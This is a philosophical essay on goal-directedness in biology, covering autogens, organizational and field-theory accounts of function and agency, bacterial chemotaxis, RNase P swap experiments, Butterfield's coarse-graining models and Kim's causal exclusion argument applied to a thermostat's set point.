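In reciprocal catalysis, molecule A speeds up the production of molecule B, and B speeds up the production of A. Their numbers grow faster and faster until the raw materials run short or the molecules drift too far apart to meet. In self-assembly, molecules fit together to form a closed shell, as proteins do in the coat of a virus. The growing shell removes loose molecules from the surrounding fluid, and growth stops when too few remain.

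Now suppose that the catalysis also releases shell molecules as a by-product. These replace the ones that growing shells use up, so shells form most readily where catalysis is fastest. A shell that closes there will probably trap some of the catalysts. This keeps them together but cuts them off from their raw materials, so catalysis stops before the raw materials run out. If something later breaks the shell in a place with fresh raw materials, catalysis starts again and produces more shell molecules until a new shell closes. If the contents scatter widely enough, two shells may form instead of one.

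The autogen is still a model. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call it "potentially realizable" and note that both processes are common in living things, but they only reason about its likely behavior and report no experiment that produced one. Anyone who built one in a laboratory would have to show that shells usually close around both catalysts, because a shell that trapped only one could not repair itself.

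If it worked, the autogen would help to explain how goal-directed systems arose as well as how they last. Natural selection requires things that reproduce, and reproduction takes work, so selection cannot explain the first reproducers. An autogen might form by ordinary chemistry, without ancestors, and then leave varied copies that selection could act on. It would also show a little persistence, returning to a closed state after many kinds of damage even though it has no sensor or comparator. But it is a limited model of an organism, because a sealed autogen does nothing until something breaks it, while a heart has to keep working to stay alive.

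### Hard cases for the organizational account

Reproductive organs do not fit the definition well. A Pacific salmon's eggs do nothing to keep the fish alive, and it dies soon after spawning. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual. They suggest that these traits have a function in a larger self-maintaining system that individuals are part of, such as a lineage, in which each generation produces the next. They admit that nobody has yet developed a theory of such systems. The suggestion also brings back much of what the account was meant to avoid, because it implies that a salmon has eggs because earlier salmon had eggs that hatched. This is close to the selected-effect explanation, without the competition between variants.

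Malfunction raises a different problem, because a heart that cannot pump contributes nothing to the body and so might seem to have no function to fail at. Mossio and colleagues reply that functions belong to types of parts in a class of systems with a similar organization. The human way of staying alive requires a heart that pumps, so a heart that the body still maintains but that cannot pump is defective.

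This reply is less clear for parts that a person can live without. According to Mossio and colleagues, people who go blind shift to a way of maintaining themselves that does not rely on their eyes. We can then describe the eyes as defective if we compare the person with sighted people, or as having lost their function, like the eyes of a cavefish, if we compare the person with others who live without sight. Mossio and colleagues accept that such judgments depend on context, whereas under the selected-effect theory they depend on ancestry.

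Some harmful states also sustain themselves. A tumor can release signals that make blood vessels grow into it and feed it. The body produces and maintains the tumor, but the tumor does not help to maintain the body, so the definition rightly gives it no function there. Alcohol dependence is a harder case because sudden withdrawal after years of heavy drinking can kill. The craving for alcohol may therefore help, from day to day, to keep alive the body that produces it, so it seems to meet all three conditions. Defenders of the account could call this a secondary function, tied to one way of staying alive. But because the account ranks ways of staying alive by how basic they are, not by how well the organism does in them, it can explain why the craving lasts but not why the person would be better off without it.

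Artifacts such as thermostats mostly fail the second condition, because they neither produce nor repair themselves. Mossio and colleagues leave artifacts for later work, but they suggest that an organism produces its parts and keeps maintaining them, whereas an artifact does not depend on its makers in this continuing way. The boundary is not sharp. Defenders of the account have allowed that a nest or a hive may form a larger self-maintaining system with the animals that build it. A pacemaker and its patient seem to qualify for the same reason, since the pacemaker keeps the patient alive and the patient returns to the hospital when the battery runs low.

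A homing torpedo lacks organizational closure, since it destroys itself when it succeeds, yet it corrects its course very well. So a system can be goal-directed without closure. Closure explains how some goal-directed systems last without outside repair.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that self-maintenance is not enough for agency either. They separate four ideas that writers on agency often treat as one. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it. It is goal-directed, in their narrower sense, if its activity favors the conditions that keep it viable. It is an agent only if its own organization also lets it anticipate what may happen next and adjust its interactions with the environment accordingly. It is open-ended if it can rebuild the means and norms by which it will stay viable.

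López-Díaz and Gershenson compare these conditions by deleting relations from an abstract diagram of a self-constructing system and asking which capacities the remaining diagram supports. They warn that the resulting order is not a history of how agents evolved. An autogen would presumably not count as an agent by their standard, because its shell closes whenever the chemistry allows, regardless of what is likely to happen next. Their threshold is a proposal about how to use the word "agency", with the advantage that biologists could look for anticipation in experiments.

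### Guidance from a surrounding field

Nothing in a bacterium's network of parts specifies where the sugar is. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea build a rival view, field theory, on this fact. They argue that a goal-directed entity always moves inside a larger physical structure, a field, that directs it. The field may be a chemical gradient, sunlight or the magnetic field that sea turtles follow to the beach where they hatched. On this view, persistence and plasticity have the same explanation, which is that the field surrounds the entity wherever it starts and wherever a disturbance pushes it, and can bring it back.

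Young sunflowers turn to follow the sun. The machinery that bends the stem is inside the plant, but sunflowers in a greenhouse with a fixed light source stop moving from east to west. Dung beetles provide a more direct test. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung heads away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal the ball. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe an experiment in which researchers fixed small shields to beetles' heads, blocking their view of the night sky without damaging their nerves or legs. These beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths.

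Babcock and McShea add an engineering argument similar to the objection to Mayr's programs. If a beetle relied on a stored list of every step away from the pile, a single stumble would make the rest of the list useless.

They apply the same reasoning to embryos. A gene inside one cell contains no map of the spine the cell will help form, so the guidance must come from something about as large as the spine, such as a chemical gradient across the tissue. Experiments on flatworms support this reasoning. After researchers cut off a worm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of the remaining body, the worm grew a head at each end. When they cut it again, it regrew both heads, although its genes had not changed.

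The electrical field here is inside the worm. Babcock and McShea say that a field has to be outside the thing it guides, here the worm's cells, but need not be outside the whole organism. This brings their view closer to the organizational one. Deacon and García-Valdecasas agree that each process in an organism depends on conditions outside that process, but they argue that in a living system the processes produce these conditions for one another. The guidance for each part then comes from elsewhere in the organism.

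Babcock and McShea answer that the fields in an embryo also have an outside source, because natural selection, and therefore the species' environment, shaped them. But this explains only how the fields originated. McShea himself has pointed out that natural selection does not steer a bacterium while it is swimming, and the ancient environment likewise does not steer a cell in today's embryo.

### A gradient guides only what can respond to it

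A sugar gradient can surround both a grain of sand and a bacterium, but only the bacterium climbs it. Babcock and McShea accept that fields are necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they concede that field theory cannot predict whether a given entity will respond to a field, and that we have to study the mechanisms inside it to find out. Still, they argue that mechanisms and guidance are different kinds of cause. A torpedo's electronics, for example, are essential to its homing, but only the sound from the target ship carries information about where the ship is.

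This answer is right about where the target is, but guidance also requires something that determines what the target is. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room from the air, but the setting on its dial determines whether 18 degrees is too cold. Likewise, the same light can attract one animal and repel another.

Babcock and McShea consider an organism that moves toward light early in its life and away from it later, because a gene has switched. They argue that there are probably two goal-directed systems here. In their view, light directs the organism's movement, even though the gene appears to, and if the gene's switching is itself goal-directed, a larger field in the developing body directs the gene. That may explain why the gene switched when it did, but the light alone still does not determine whether the organism moves toward it or away from it at any given time.

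An organism's internal state can sometimes guide it for a while without the external field. Young sunflowers, for example, turn back toward the east during the night, before there is any sun to follow. Earlier days of sunlight have set their internal clock, so the information originally came from outside but is inside the plant when the plant uses it. A bacterium does something similar over seconds when it compares the present concentration of a chemical with its record of the recent past.

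The notion of a field is also very broad. Babcock and McShea count the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field that directs migrating caribou toward places with fewer insects. On their view, gravity also directs a falling rock, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed to a minimal degree. They reply that the notion of a mechanism is at least as broad and that goal-directedness comes in degrees, but the second point is useful only with a way to measure those degrees.

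### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose such a measure. They define persistence as how much more likely an entity is to move toward the goal than it would be by chance. They define plasticity by how much the entity's path lengthens when it starts farther from the goal, compared with the path of an entity that heads straight there. They don't measure arrival alone, because on a line or a flat surface without barriers even a random wanderer will eventually reach the goal.

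A simple example shows how the two properties are related. Suppose a cell moves along a line in equal steps, and each step takes it toward the food with probability *p*. On average it gains 2*p* − 1 units of distance per step, so from a distance *D* it needs an average of

*D*/(2*p* − 1) steps.

Each extra unit of distance adds 1.25 steps to the average path if *p* is 0.9, and five steps if *p* is 0.6. In this example, persistence, *p*, completely determines plasticity. In a real dish the two can vary separately, for instance if the gradient is too faint to follow far from the food. Lee and McShea applied their measures to *E. coli* swimming up a gradient of attractant and to a person following a heat gradient. They concluded that persistence and plasticity seem to be partly independent, so goal-directedness, like intelligence, may combine several abilities.

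Lee and McShea acknowledge limits to the measures. The measures require many recorded paths and a goal that is external, fairly stable and attractive, which excludes the beetle fleeing the dung pile. They also cannot be used to determine whether a system is goal-directed in the first place. And they do not settle the dispute about where guidance comes from, because a cell can get the same bad score whether its receptors are poor or the gradient is faint.

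### Agency as internal control

Babcock and McShea argue that fields direct everything that pursues a goal, including organisms. An organism still directs itself, and so is an agent, to the extent that both the directing field and the part it directs are inside it. They contrast two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out against their will. The other swims out to escape noisy children, and although the noise comes from outside, the swimmer's own wish for quiet directs the muscles. Agency increases with the number of levels of direction inside the organism, so a beetle has more than a bacterium and a person has more than a beetle. Even a hurricane has a little, because its large rotating mass directs its eye.

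Babcock and McShea accept the surprising consequence that a bacterium in a uniform broth has more agency than one climbing a food gradient, because nothing outside limits where it goes. The bacterium in the broth may starve, but they see no reason why more agency should always be better. The opposite result seems natural on the organizational account of Alvaro Moreno and Mossio, because the cell's steering contributes to its survival only when there is a gradient to climb. The threshold that López-Díaz and Gershenson propose also concerns how an organism adjusts its interactions with its surroundings, not how free it is of them.

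One of Babcock and McShea's examples counts against their conclusion. They say that agency requires control, and that people who throw dice determine how the dice land but do not control it. A bacterium in a uniform broth is in much the same position. Its motors determine when it tumbles, but each tumble leaves it pointing in a more or less random direction, so it has no control over where it ends up. Removing the gradient takes away an outside influence on the cell's route without giving the cell control over it.

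### Changing the gradient and changing the receptor

An experiment with *E. coli* could separate what the field contributes from what the cell contributes. Suppose a biologist places a source of the attractant aspartate at the left or right end of a channel and uses three strains. One strain is normal. Another lacks the receptor for aspartate. In the third, an altered receptor makes CheA more active when aspartate binds, instead of less active, so these cells tumble more as the concentration rises. The mechanism of chemotaxis leads us to expect these results:

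| | Source on the left | Source on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal receptor | Cells drift left | Cells drift right |
| No receptor | No drift | No drift |
| Reversed receptor | Cells drift right | Cells drift left |

Moving the source changes the direction in which normal cells travel without changing how they are built, as we would expect from field theory. Changing the receptor also changes the result, even though the gradient stays the same. Field theory can treat this as a change of mechanism, but the reversed receptor turns an attractant into a repellent rather than just making the response weaker or stronger.

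Suppose the biologist now tosses one coin to choose the side of the source and another to choose between the normal and the reversed strain. If we know only where the source is, or only which receptor the cells have, the chance that they will drift left is one half. If we know both, we can predict the direction. In this experiment, then, neither the gradient nor the receptor alone guides the cells.

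Outside the laboratory, neighboring cells usually have similar receptors while food is found in many places, so the position of the food accounts for most of the differences in where they swim. That is why field theory is convincing for beetles and bacteria. But if we put the normal and reversed strains in the same channel, both are exposed to the same gradient, so only the receptor can account for the difference in where they swim.

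The organizational account applies over a longer time. Suppose the biologist puts normal cells in two channels, one with a source of aspartate, which attracts and feeds them, and one with a source of α-methylaspartate, which attracts them but does not feed them. Neither channel contains any other food. For the first few minutes, the cells would swim up both gradients, and field theory would describe the two channels in the same way. After many hours, the cells around the α-methylaspartate would run out of material and energy to replace their receptors and motors, and would stop steering. In the aspartate channel, steering would still be helping the cells get the food they use to replace these parts.

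## The argument that goals act from the top down

Each of these channels operates through molecules, but some scientists argue that describing the molecules leaves out a higher-level cause, such as the whole organism or its goal. The psychologist Donald Campbell named this idea in *‘Downward Causation’ in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* (1974). He offered it as an answer to radical reductionism, according to Lancaster University's *Downward causation (or macrocausation)*, and accepted that the parts also constrain the whole. Information Philosopher's *downward causation* traces the idea back to the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who in 1965 gave the example of a wheel that rolls downhill and carries its atoms along with it.

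### Campbell's termite

Campbell's example was the jaw of a worker termite. As Counterbalance retells it, the jaw suits gnawing so well that an engineer with the same materials could hardly improve on it. The bottom-up explanation is that the termite's genes specify proteins, which form the jaw. Campbell thought this explanation incomplete because it leaves out why the termite has that DNA rather than any of the countless other possible sequences. The rest of the explanation is selection. Termites with better jaws fed their colonies better, so the genes for those jaws spread. What whole termites did with their jaws therefore affected which molecules later termites contained.

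This is a sound explanation of origins, but it is less clear that the causation runs downward in any surprising sense. Schmietendorf points out that a stone breaking a window also disrupts molecular bonds, and nobody finds that mysterious. The controversial claim is that a whole acts on its own parts, as Sperry's wheel is meant to do. The termite case is more like the stone and the window, because one generation's gnawing affects another generation's DNA.

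A bottom-up account can also include selection. Campbell's version seems incomplete because it starts with the DNA of a living termite. If we extended it back to cover the termite's ancestors, the wood they ate and the colonies that starved, it would contain every event that makes up selection. It would also be so long that a reader might never notice that the surviving colonies all had good jaws. That is a reason to want the shorter explanation too, but it does not show that the longer one omits a cause.

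Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument on a larger scale in *Biocosmology*. They ask why any particular organism or biological molecule exists when far more possible ones do not. A chain of 100 amino acids, for example, can have 20^100 sequences, or about 10^130, so life can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. They conclude that we need functional explanations alongside reductionist ones, and that we will never understand life by calculating it forward from initial conditions. The number of possibilities does make such a calculation hopeless, but a process can be too complicated to calculate even if its lower-level causes fix every step.

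### Ellis's five kinds

In 2008 George Ellis divided top-down causation into five kinds. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield quotes or summarizes them in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*:

- **Algorithmic:** a system's structure and its boundary and starting conditions uniquely determine the outcome, as a program and its data determine what a computer prints.
- **Non-adaptive information control:** a feedback loop drives a system toward a fixed goal, as the body does with its temperature.
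- **Adaptive selection:** an environment preserves the variants that suit it and eliminates the others, as when a steering loop spreads among bacteria.
- **Adaptive information control:** the goals of a feedback loop themselves change with experience, as when an animal learns to seek a new food.
- **Intelligent top-down causation:** an agent uses symbols to work out what would follow from choosing one goal or another, as people do when they plan.

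Ellis distinguishes fixed feedback from adaptive selection because a feedback loop already contains the goal it reaches, whereas selection creates systems that fit their surroundings, such as the termite's jaw. The claim that goals act from the top down may therefore be about how a system arose or about what keeps it on course, and evidence for one may not support the other.

All five kinds rest on a broad definition of a cause. *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (Ellis, 2012) says X has a causal effect on Y if changing X reliably changes Y in a given context. Top-down causes are easy to find by this definition, even in physics. The average density of the early universe affected how fast it expanded and cooled, which affected its nuclear reactions and so how much helium they produced. Ellis says such effects work through the laws of physics, and he accepts that other people may prefer to call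 them "contextual effects". A thermostat's set point is also a cause by this definition, so goals count as causes, but this leaves open whether the lower-level causes were already enough to produce the effect.

### The argument from equivalence classes

Auletta and colleagues give an argument that is meant to close this gap. They use "operation" for a particular pathway of chemical interactions. Cells splice RNA, for example, by several chemically different operations that all end with usable messenger RNA. In numbered steps, the argument is:

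1. Different operations can have the same outcome.
2. A goal groups all the operations that produce the required outcome into one functional equivalence class, however they work.
3. A feedback loop checks the outcome against the goal, and retains whichever operation meets it.
4. One member of the class can therefore replace another without changing the result.
5. So the class explains the result, and no single operation does.
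6. The class depends on the goal, which belongs to a higher level.
7. The goal is therefore a top-down cause, and no lower-level explanation can replace it.

The first four steps apply to any house with a gas furnace, an electric heater and a thermostat that switches to one when the other fails. Step 5 depends on what we want to explain. The room was warm every evening last winter, although the furnace broke down twice, because one heater or the other was always working. If we ask why the room is warm tonight, the explanation is the furnace. To reach step 7, Auletta and colleagues would have to show that tonight's furnace, thermometer, wiring and air are not enough to warm the room, and the first six steps don't show this.

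Step 2 also needs a mechanism. A goal can group operations together only if some part of the system responds to them in the same way. In the house, this part is the thermometer, which responds to the air temperature regardless of the fuel. Auletta and colleagues nearly make this point when they write that a controller recognizes an operation by a "mark", a single feature that reliably goes with the outcome. But a sensor that responds only to the mark is a physical object, and a bottom-up explanation can include it.

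What a system steers toward can also differ from what benefits it. Aspartate and α-methylaspartate are equivalent in their effect on the steering loop in *E. coli*, but not in their effect on the cell's survival. If "the goal" defines a class of equivalent molecules, we have to say whether they are equivalent for steering or for survival. Only the class that depends on the receptor predicts where the cell will swim.

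Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, gives a more modest version of the idea. She proposes that in many adaptive systems the components together produce large-scale properties, estimate them, and adjust their behavior to the estimates. She calls this adjustment downward causation. On her account, a large-scale property affects the components through their estimates of it, which we can look for with ordinary experiments.

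### Dynamic causes and formal causes

Auletta and colleagues distinguish dynamic causes, which act by exchanging energy, charge or another physical quantity, from formal causes, which restrict what can happen. Heat is a dynamic cause when it melts ice. When a cell copies its DNA, the surroundings of the molecules allow only certain reactions, and this restriction is a formal cause. A formal cause can make a difference only in combination with dynamic ones. In their account, an organism's goal and the structure of its feedback loop restrict what happens, while the molecules in the loop are the dynamic causes. The goal adds no energy, so energy and the other conserved quantities still balance.

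Auletta and colleagues think this is enough to keep the physical world causally closed, which normally means that physical events have sufficient physical causes. But the conservation laws don't determine everything that happens. If an atomic nucleus at rest splits into two equal halves, conservation of energy and momentum requires the halves to fly apart in opposite directions at the same speed, but they can do so along any line. An influence that settled the line would break neither law but would still be an additional cause. The distinction between dynamic and formal causes therefore shows how top-down causation could respect the conservation laws, but not whether formal causes add anything to lower-level ones.

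In the DNA example, they seem to add nothing, because the restriction comes from enzymes and other molecules with particular shapes and charges. Auletta and colleagues similarly concede that boundary conditions in general may be complicated effects of more elementary processes. Farnsworth (2025), in *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems*, also separates formal causes, which he calls cybernetic, from physical forces constrained by physical patterns. He proposes that only the physical kind actually happens in the world.

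### Swapping the RNA of an essential enzyme

Because of this concession, Auletta and colleagues rest their case on control by information, and they look for evidence of it in living cells. Their main example is ribonuclease P (RNase P), an enzyme that bacteria need to survive. It cuts a surplus piece off the front end of transfer RNAs, the molecules that bring amino acids to the cell's protein-making machinery. In bacteria it consists of an RNA, which does the cutting, and a small protein that assists it. The RNA has a different structure in *E. coli* ("type A") than in the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* ("type B"). In the test tube, the *B. subtilis* enzyme prefers uncut to cut transfer RNA by a factor of 1,600, and the *E. coli* enzyme by a factor of only 3.

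In *Type A and B RNase P RNAs are interchangeable in vivo*, Wegscheid, Condon and Hartmann (2006) swapped the RNase P RNAs of *E. coli* and *B. subtilis*. Each bacterium kept its own RNase P protein, so the resulting enzymes were hybrids. The researchers built a strain of *B. subtilis* that could use its own RNA gene only when given the chemical IPTG, and it did not grow without IPTG. After they inserted a single copy of the *E. coli* gene, the strain grew without IPTG and doubled every 57 minutes, compared with 56 minutes for ordinary *B. subtilis*. *E. coli* cells that relied on the *B. subtilis* RNA doubled every 64 minutes, compared with 75 minutes for cells that received the *E. coli* gene in the same way. The detailed results also appear in Wegscheid's (2006) dissertation, *In vitro and in vivo investigations on the interaction of bacterial RNase P*.

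The enzymes still differed chemically. When the researchers extracted them and tested them on mutant transfer RNAs, the enzymes with *E. coli* RNA often cut in the wrong place, while those with *B. subtilis* RNA did not, whichever protein they had.

Auletta and colleagues interpret the exchange as a sign that the cell controls its enzymes from above and can use either RNA because both serve its goal. Wegscheid and colleagues looked for the explanation in features that both types of enzyme have kept from a common ancestor. In every combination they considered, the protein makes the RNA bind uncut transfer RNA at least 700 times more strongly, probably by stabilizing a core that both RNAs share. According to the dissertation, about 40 of the RNA's 350 to 450 units are the same in all known bacteria, and these cluster near where the transfer RNA binds. The researchers also warned that the hybrids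 might have defects under stress that did not show up in their experiment.

Auletta and colleagues admit that this explanation "cannot be completely ruled out". As a better test, they propose replacing one molecule with another that evolved the same function independently, such as a protein with an RNA. They predict that the function would survive and believe this would unambiguously demonstrate top-down causation.

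Weber, Hartig and colleagues did nearly this experiment in *Playing RNase P Evolution* (2014). The RNase P in the nucleus of a yeast cell consists of one RNA and nine proteins. The researchers replaced the gene for the RNA with a gene for a single protein from thale cress, a small flowering plant. The plant protein makes the same cut but evolved separately. The modified yeast grew almost normally on different sugars and under stress from heat, salt and several poisons. Grown together with ordinary yeast for dozens of generations, the modified yeast took over in one genetic background and nearly disappeared in another.

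So the prediction was largely correct, but it also follows from ordinary chemistry. Both enzymes cut the same bond, and what the transfer RNA does afterward depends on its trimmed end, whichever enzyme trimmed it. The result would favor top-down causation only if a bottom-up account predicted something else. Weber and colleagues explain the result as an extreme case of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same function.

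These experiments also show little sign of the feedback that step 3 requires. When Weber and colleagues attached the plant gene to weaker promoters (stretches of DNA that affect how much of a protein a cell makes), the yeast grew much more slowly. A feedback loop that responded to the supply of transfer RNA might have increased production of the enzyme until there was enough, but the researchers had to provide a strong promoter themselves.

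Such experiments distinguish working enzymes from useless ones mainly by whether the cells survive. In *By Any Other Name* (2012), researchers replaced the protein part of *E. coli*'s RNase P with foreign versions, and a version that did not work killed all the cells. Even the foreign versions that worked could affect the cells' fitness, so operations may be only roughly equivalent. This looks like what Ellis calls adaptive selection, and it is not evidence that a cell uses feedback to choose among its enzymes.

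The swaps do establish multiple realizability, since very different molecules can perform the same function. Ellis regards this as a key feature of top-down causation. The same program can run on transistors, relays, water valves or interacting molecules, so he concludes that the lower-level physics does not drive the result. But multiple realizability is too common to support that conclusion, because it also occurs where no goal is in control. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* points out that a tossed coin can land heads by many different paths, and that the molecules in frozen water can be arranged in many different ways.

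Butterfield agrees with Elliott Sober that multiple realizability does not prevent a lower-level explanation either. We can explain why yeast has usable transfer RNA by saying that either its own enzyme or the plant protein cuts off the surplus piece. The "or" makes the explanation clumsier, but it is still an explanation.

### Goals that come from outside

A thermostat is a difficult case for Auletta and colleagues because it seems to do everything they call information control by purely mechanical means. They reply that people built it to act in a certain way, so its goal was already in it. On the most charitable reading, they mean that a thermostat is not purely mechanical, because it carries out a human purpose.

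Auletta and colleagues say that genes determine the goals of simple organisms, and selection made those genes common. A bacterium's goal, like a thermostat's, was therefore set in advance by something outside it. If a goal from an outside source does not count, the bacterium's goal does not count either. If the source makes no difference, then a thermostat's set point controls its furnace in the same sense that a bacterium's goal controls its motors, and we already have a complete mechanical explanation of thermostats.

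Auletta and colleagues could answer that a bacterium differs from a thermostat in two ways. Selection, unlike an engineer, has no purposes, and steering benefits the bacterium, whereas a warm room does nothing for the thermostat. These differences matter to whose goal it is, but they don't change how the goal produces behavior. Like Swampman, an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell would behave as the original does, even if a chemist had assembled it and so given it its goal.

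Other parts of their work also fit badly with the reply. In the better test they propose, the replacement RNA may come from a laboratory. Ellis's 2012 essay uses computers as a leading example of top-down causation, although people build and program them. Counting thermostats as top-down causation would be more consistent, but then top-down causation is compatible with a complete bottom-up explanation, and step 7 fails.

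### Butterfield's models

In a sympathetic reply to Ellis, Butterfield shows that the standard mathematics of changing systems can describe much of what Ellis calls top-down causation. Each detailed state of a system is a micro-state, and a rule *T* gives the micro-state that follows it. Butterfield then groups the micro-states into macro-states, which ignore some of the detail. This grouping is called coarse-graining.

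The two levels mesh if the present macro-state is enough to determine the next one. Let *C*(*s*) be the macro-state that contains the micro-state *s*. The levels mesh if, for any two micro-states,

*C*(*s*₁) = *C*(*s*₂) implies *C*(*T*(*s*₁)) = *C*(*T*(*s*₂)).

Suppose a cold room has a working heater, either gas or electric. These are two micro-states of the macro-state "cold", and both lead to "warm", so we can predict what will happen without knowing which type of heater the room has. If we add a micro-state in which the heater is broken, the room may stay cold, so "cold" no longer determines what happens next. We can make the macro-state determine the outcome again by dividing "cold" into "cold with a working heater" and "cold without one". "Cold with a working heater" plays the same role as a functional equivalence class because it groups different mechanisms that have the same outcome.

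Butterfield treats meshing as a simplified model of Ellis's algorithmic kind. He offers two models of feedback with a fixed goal. In "conforming", every macro-state leads to the desired one, *C**, so the room ends up warm whether it starts cold, warm or hot. At the lower level, the rule *T* only has to take every micro-state to some micro-state within *C**. In "culling", a system already in *C** stays there, and any other system goes to a "rubbish" state, as when a factory inspector throws away bolts of the wrong size.

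Conforming captures a goal-directed system's ability to reach the same state from many starting points, but it leaves out the mechanism, so it applies to a marble in a bowl as well as to a thermostat. Butterfield says his framework could describe rules that reduce the difference between the present state and the goal, with more definitions and notation.

His model of adaptive selection uses culling. A population lives in a constant environment, which determines the favored macro-state *C**. In each round, culling removes every individual that is not in *C**, and a newcomer in a random state takes each empty place. The survivors stay as they are. Suppose that one individual in ten starts in *C** and that each newcomer has a one in ten chance of being in it. After *t* rounds, the expected share of individuals outside *C** is

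0.9^(*t* + 1),

which falls below 1% after 43 rounds. The population comes to fit its environment although the newcomers are random.

Natural selection does more than this, because real newcomers inherit their parents' traits and can improve on them. The model also has no micro-states, and Butterfield acknowledges that it therefore cannot represent top-down causation as it stands. He argues that one could add micro-states and a lower-level rule that meshes with the model.

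In Butterfield's version of adaptive information control, each individual's goal depends on its own history and its environment's. The individual changes at random until it reaches its current goal, then stays there. Butterfield admits that this does not deserve to be called control, feedback or learning. He leaves out Ellis's intelligent kind.

These models still allow explanations in terms of goals. When the levels mesh, we can predict the next macro-state from the present one alone. The models also allow goals to be causes, at least in the sense that the outcome depends on the goal, since a system with a different *C** ends up in a different state. Butterfield accepts that there are causes at higher levels. But he thinks that causation is more than the dependence of one quantity on another, and that Ellis's kinds of top-down causation need more than his own framework provides.

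Irreducible downward causation has no role in the models. If *T* gives the next micro-state for each present one, the macro-state determines nothing further. A different goal means a different rule *T* or, if the dial is part of the system, a different starting micro-state, because turning the dial moves its atoms.

This does not refute irreducible downward causation, because Butterfield assumed a complete lower-level rule. Ellis (2023), in *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, rejects that assumption, arguing that no physical level is causally complete by itself and that randomness among molecules helps to make agency possible. But randomness alone does not give goals a causal role. Butterfield's framework also covers rules that allow several next micro-states, and which one occurs may be a matter of chance whatever the goal is.

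The strongest claim would need evidence that molecules in an organism behave differently from what the laws for smaller groups of molecules predict. Butterfield describes one way this could have happened, through the "configurational forces" discussed by the philosopher C. D. Broad. These forces would act only among many particles together and would not follow from the forces between pairs. If a cell's goal involved such forces, calculations based on pairs of molecules would give wrong predictions for the molecules in its control loop. The RNase P experiments could not have detected such errors, because they did not compare molecules' motions with any such calculation.

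## Whether lower-level causes leave anything for a goal to do

Engineers can work out what a thermostat will do from its voltages alone, and no experiment suggests that its goal exerts an extra force they are overlooking. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, writing about the mind, argued that facts like this leave higher-level causes with nothing to do. If the activity of Jennie's neurons is enough to make her eat a peach, her wanting the peach seems to add nothing. The same reasoning applies to a thermostat's set point.

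Take an electronic thermostat in a room at 21 degrees. Its sensor produces *k* millivolts for each degree, and its dial fixes a reference voltage, *V*. Whenever the sensor's voltage is below the reference, a comparator closes a relay and the furnace runs. At a room temperature of *T*, the furnace therefore runs if

*kT* < *V*, which is the same as *T* < *V*/*k*.

The ratio *V*/*k* is the set point. At first *k* is 11 and *V* is 220, so the set point is 20 degrees and the furnace is off. Someone then turns the dial until *V* is 242. The set point rises to 22 degrees and the furnace starts.

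### The exclusion argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents Kim's argument as a clash between four principles, one of which is that some events have mental causes. If we use the other three as premises and replace the mind with a set point, the argument is:

1. The physical state of the circuit is a sufficient cause of the furnace's starting.
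2. The set point is not identical to that physical state.
3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined.
4. The set point and the circuit do not overdetermine the furnace's starting.
5. So the set point does not cause the furnace to start.

Premise 1 applies the general principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If physics is partly random, the principle becomes that the physical state fixes the event's probability. Premise 2 rests on multiple realizability, which here means that different physical states can give the same set point. For example, a thermostat with a less sensitive sensor, so that *k* is 10, has a set point of 22 when *V* is only 220.

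An event is overdetermined if two independent processes are each enough to cause it, as when a lit match and a bolt of lightning set fire to a house at the same moment. The set point and the circuit are not independent in this way, because the set point supervenes on the circuit. Supervenience means that the higher level cannot differ unless the lower level does. Two thermostats with the same *V* and *k* must have the same set point, although two with the same set point can differ in *V* and *k*. In a 1991 passage quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim wrote that counting a mental and a physical event as independent sufficient causes of one action would make the action overdetermined, "which seems absurd".

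Sean Carroll's *Downward Causation* (2011) gives a physicist's version of the argument, based on closed sets of equations. A description in terms of atoms and forces has as many equations as unknowns, so it already determines the answer to every question we can ask in those terms. Adding equations for higher-level influences would usually leave no solution. This is a good argument against irreducible downward causation, but it doesn't rule out a set point defined as *V*/*k*. That definition adds one unknown together with the equation that fixes it, so the lower-level equations have the same solutions as before.

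Anyone who wants to count the set point as a cause has to reject a premise. Kim himself rejected the second. On his view, each instance of a higher-level state is identical to the physical state that realizes it, so this thermostat's set point is its ratio of voltages and causes whatever that ratio causes. The drawback is that an electronic thermostat and one with a bent metal strip, both set to 22, share only the description "a set point of 22" and no property that it names.

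Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Kim thought it followed from an intuitive understanding of causation, but Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, found little sign of that intuition in three experiments. People without philosophical training were willing to count both a higher-level property and its realizers as causes of the same effect. Defenders of premise 3 now need a better reason than common sense, though these results don't show that the premise is false.

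### Constitution instead of causation

One response questions whether the set point and the voltages can be competing causes. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, hold that causes and effects are always at the same level. On their account, a component is at a lower level than a mechanism if it contributes to what the mechanism does. The two levels are related by constitution, which means that the organized activities of the parts make up the activity of the whole.

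The philosopher Patricia Churchland found a Betty Crocker cookbook that confuses the two relations. The book correctly says that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food, but adds that the molecules then rub together and produce heat by friction. The heat consists of the molecules' motion, so it is not a further effect of that motion. Craver and Bechtel make the same point with an assassin who charges a client for stopping a general's bodily functions and then charges extra for the general's death.

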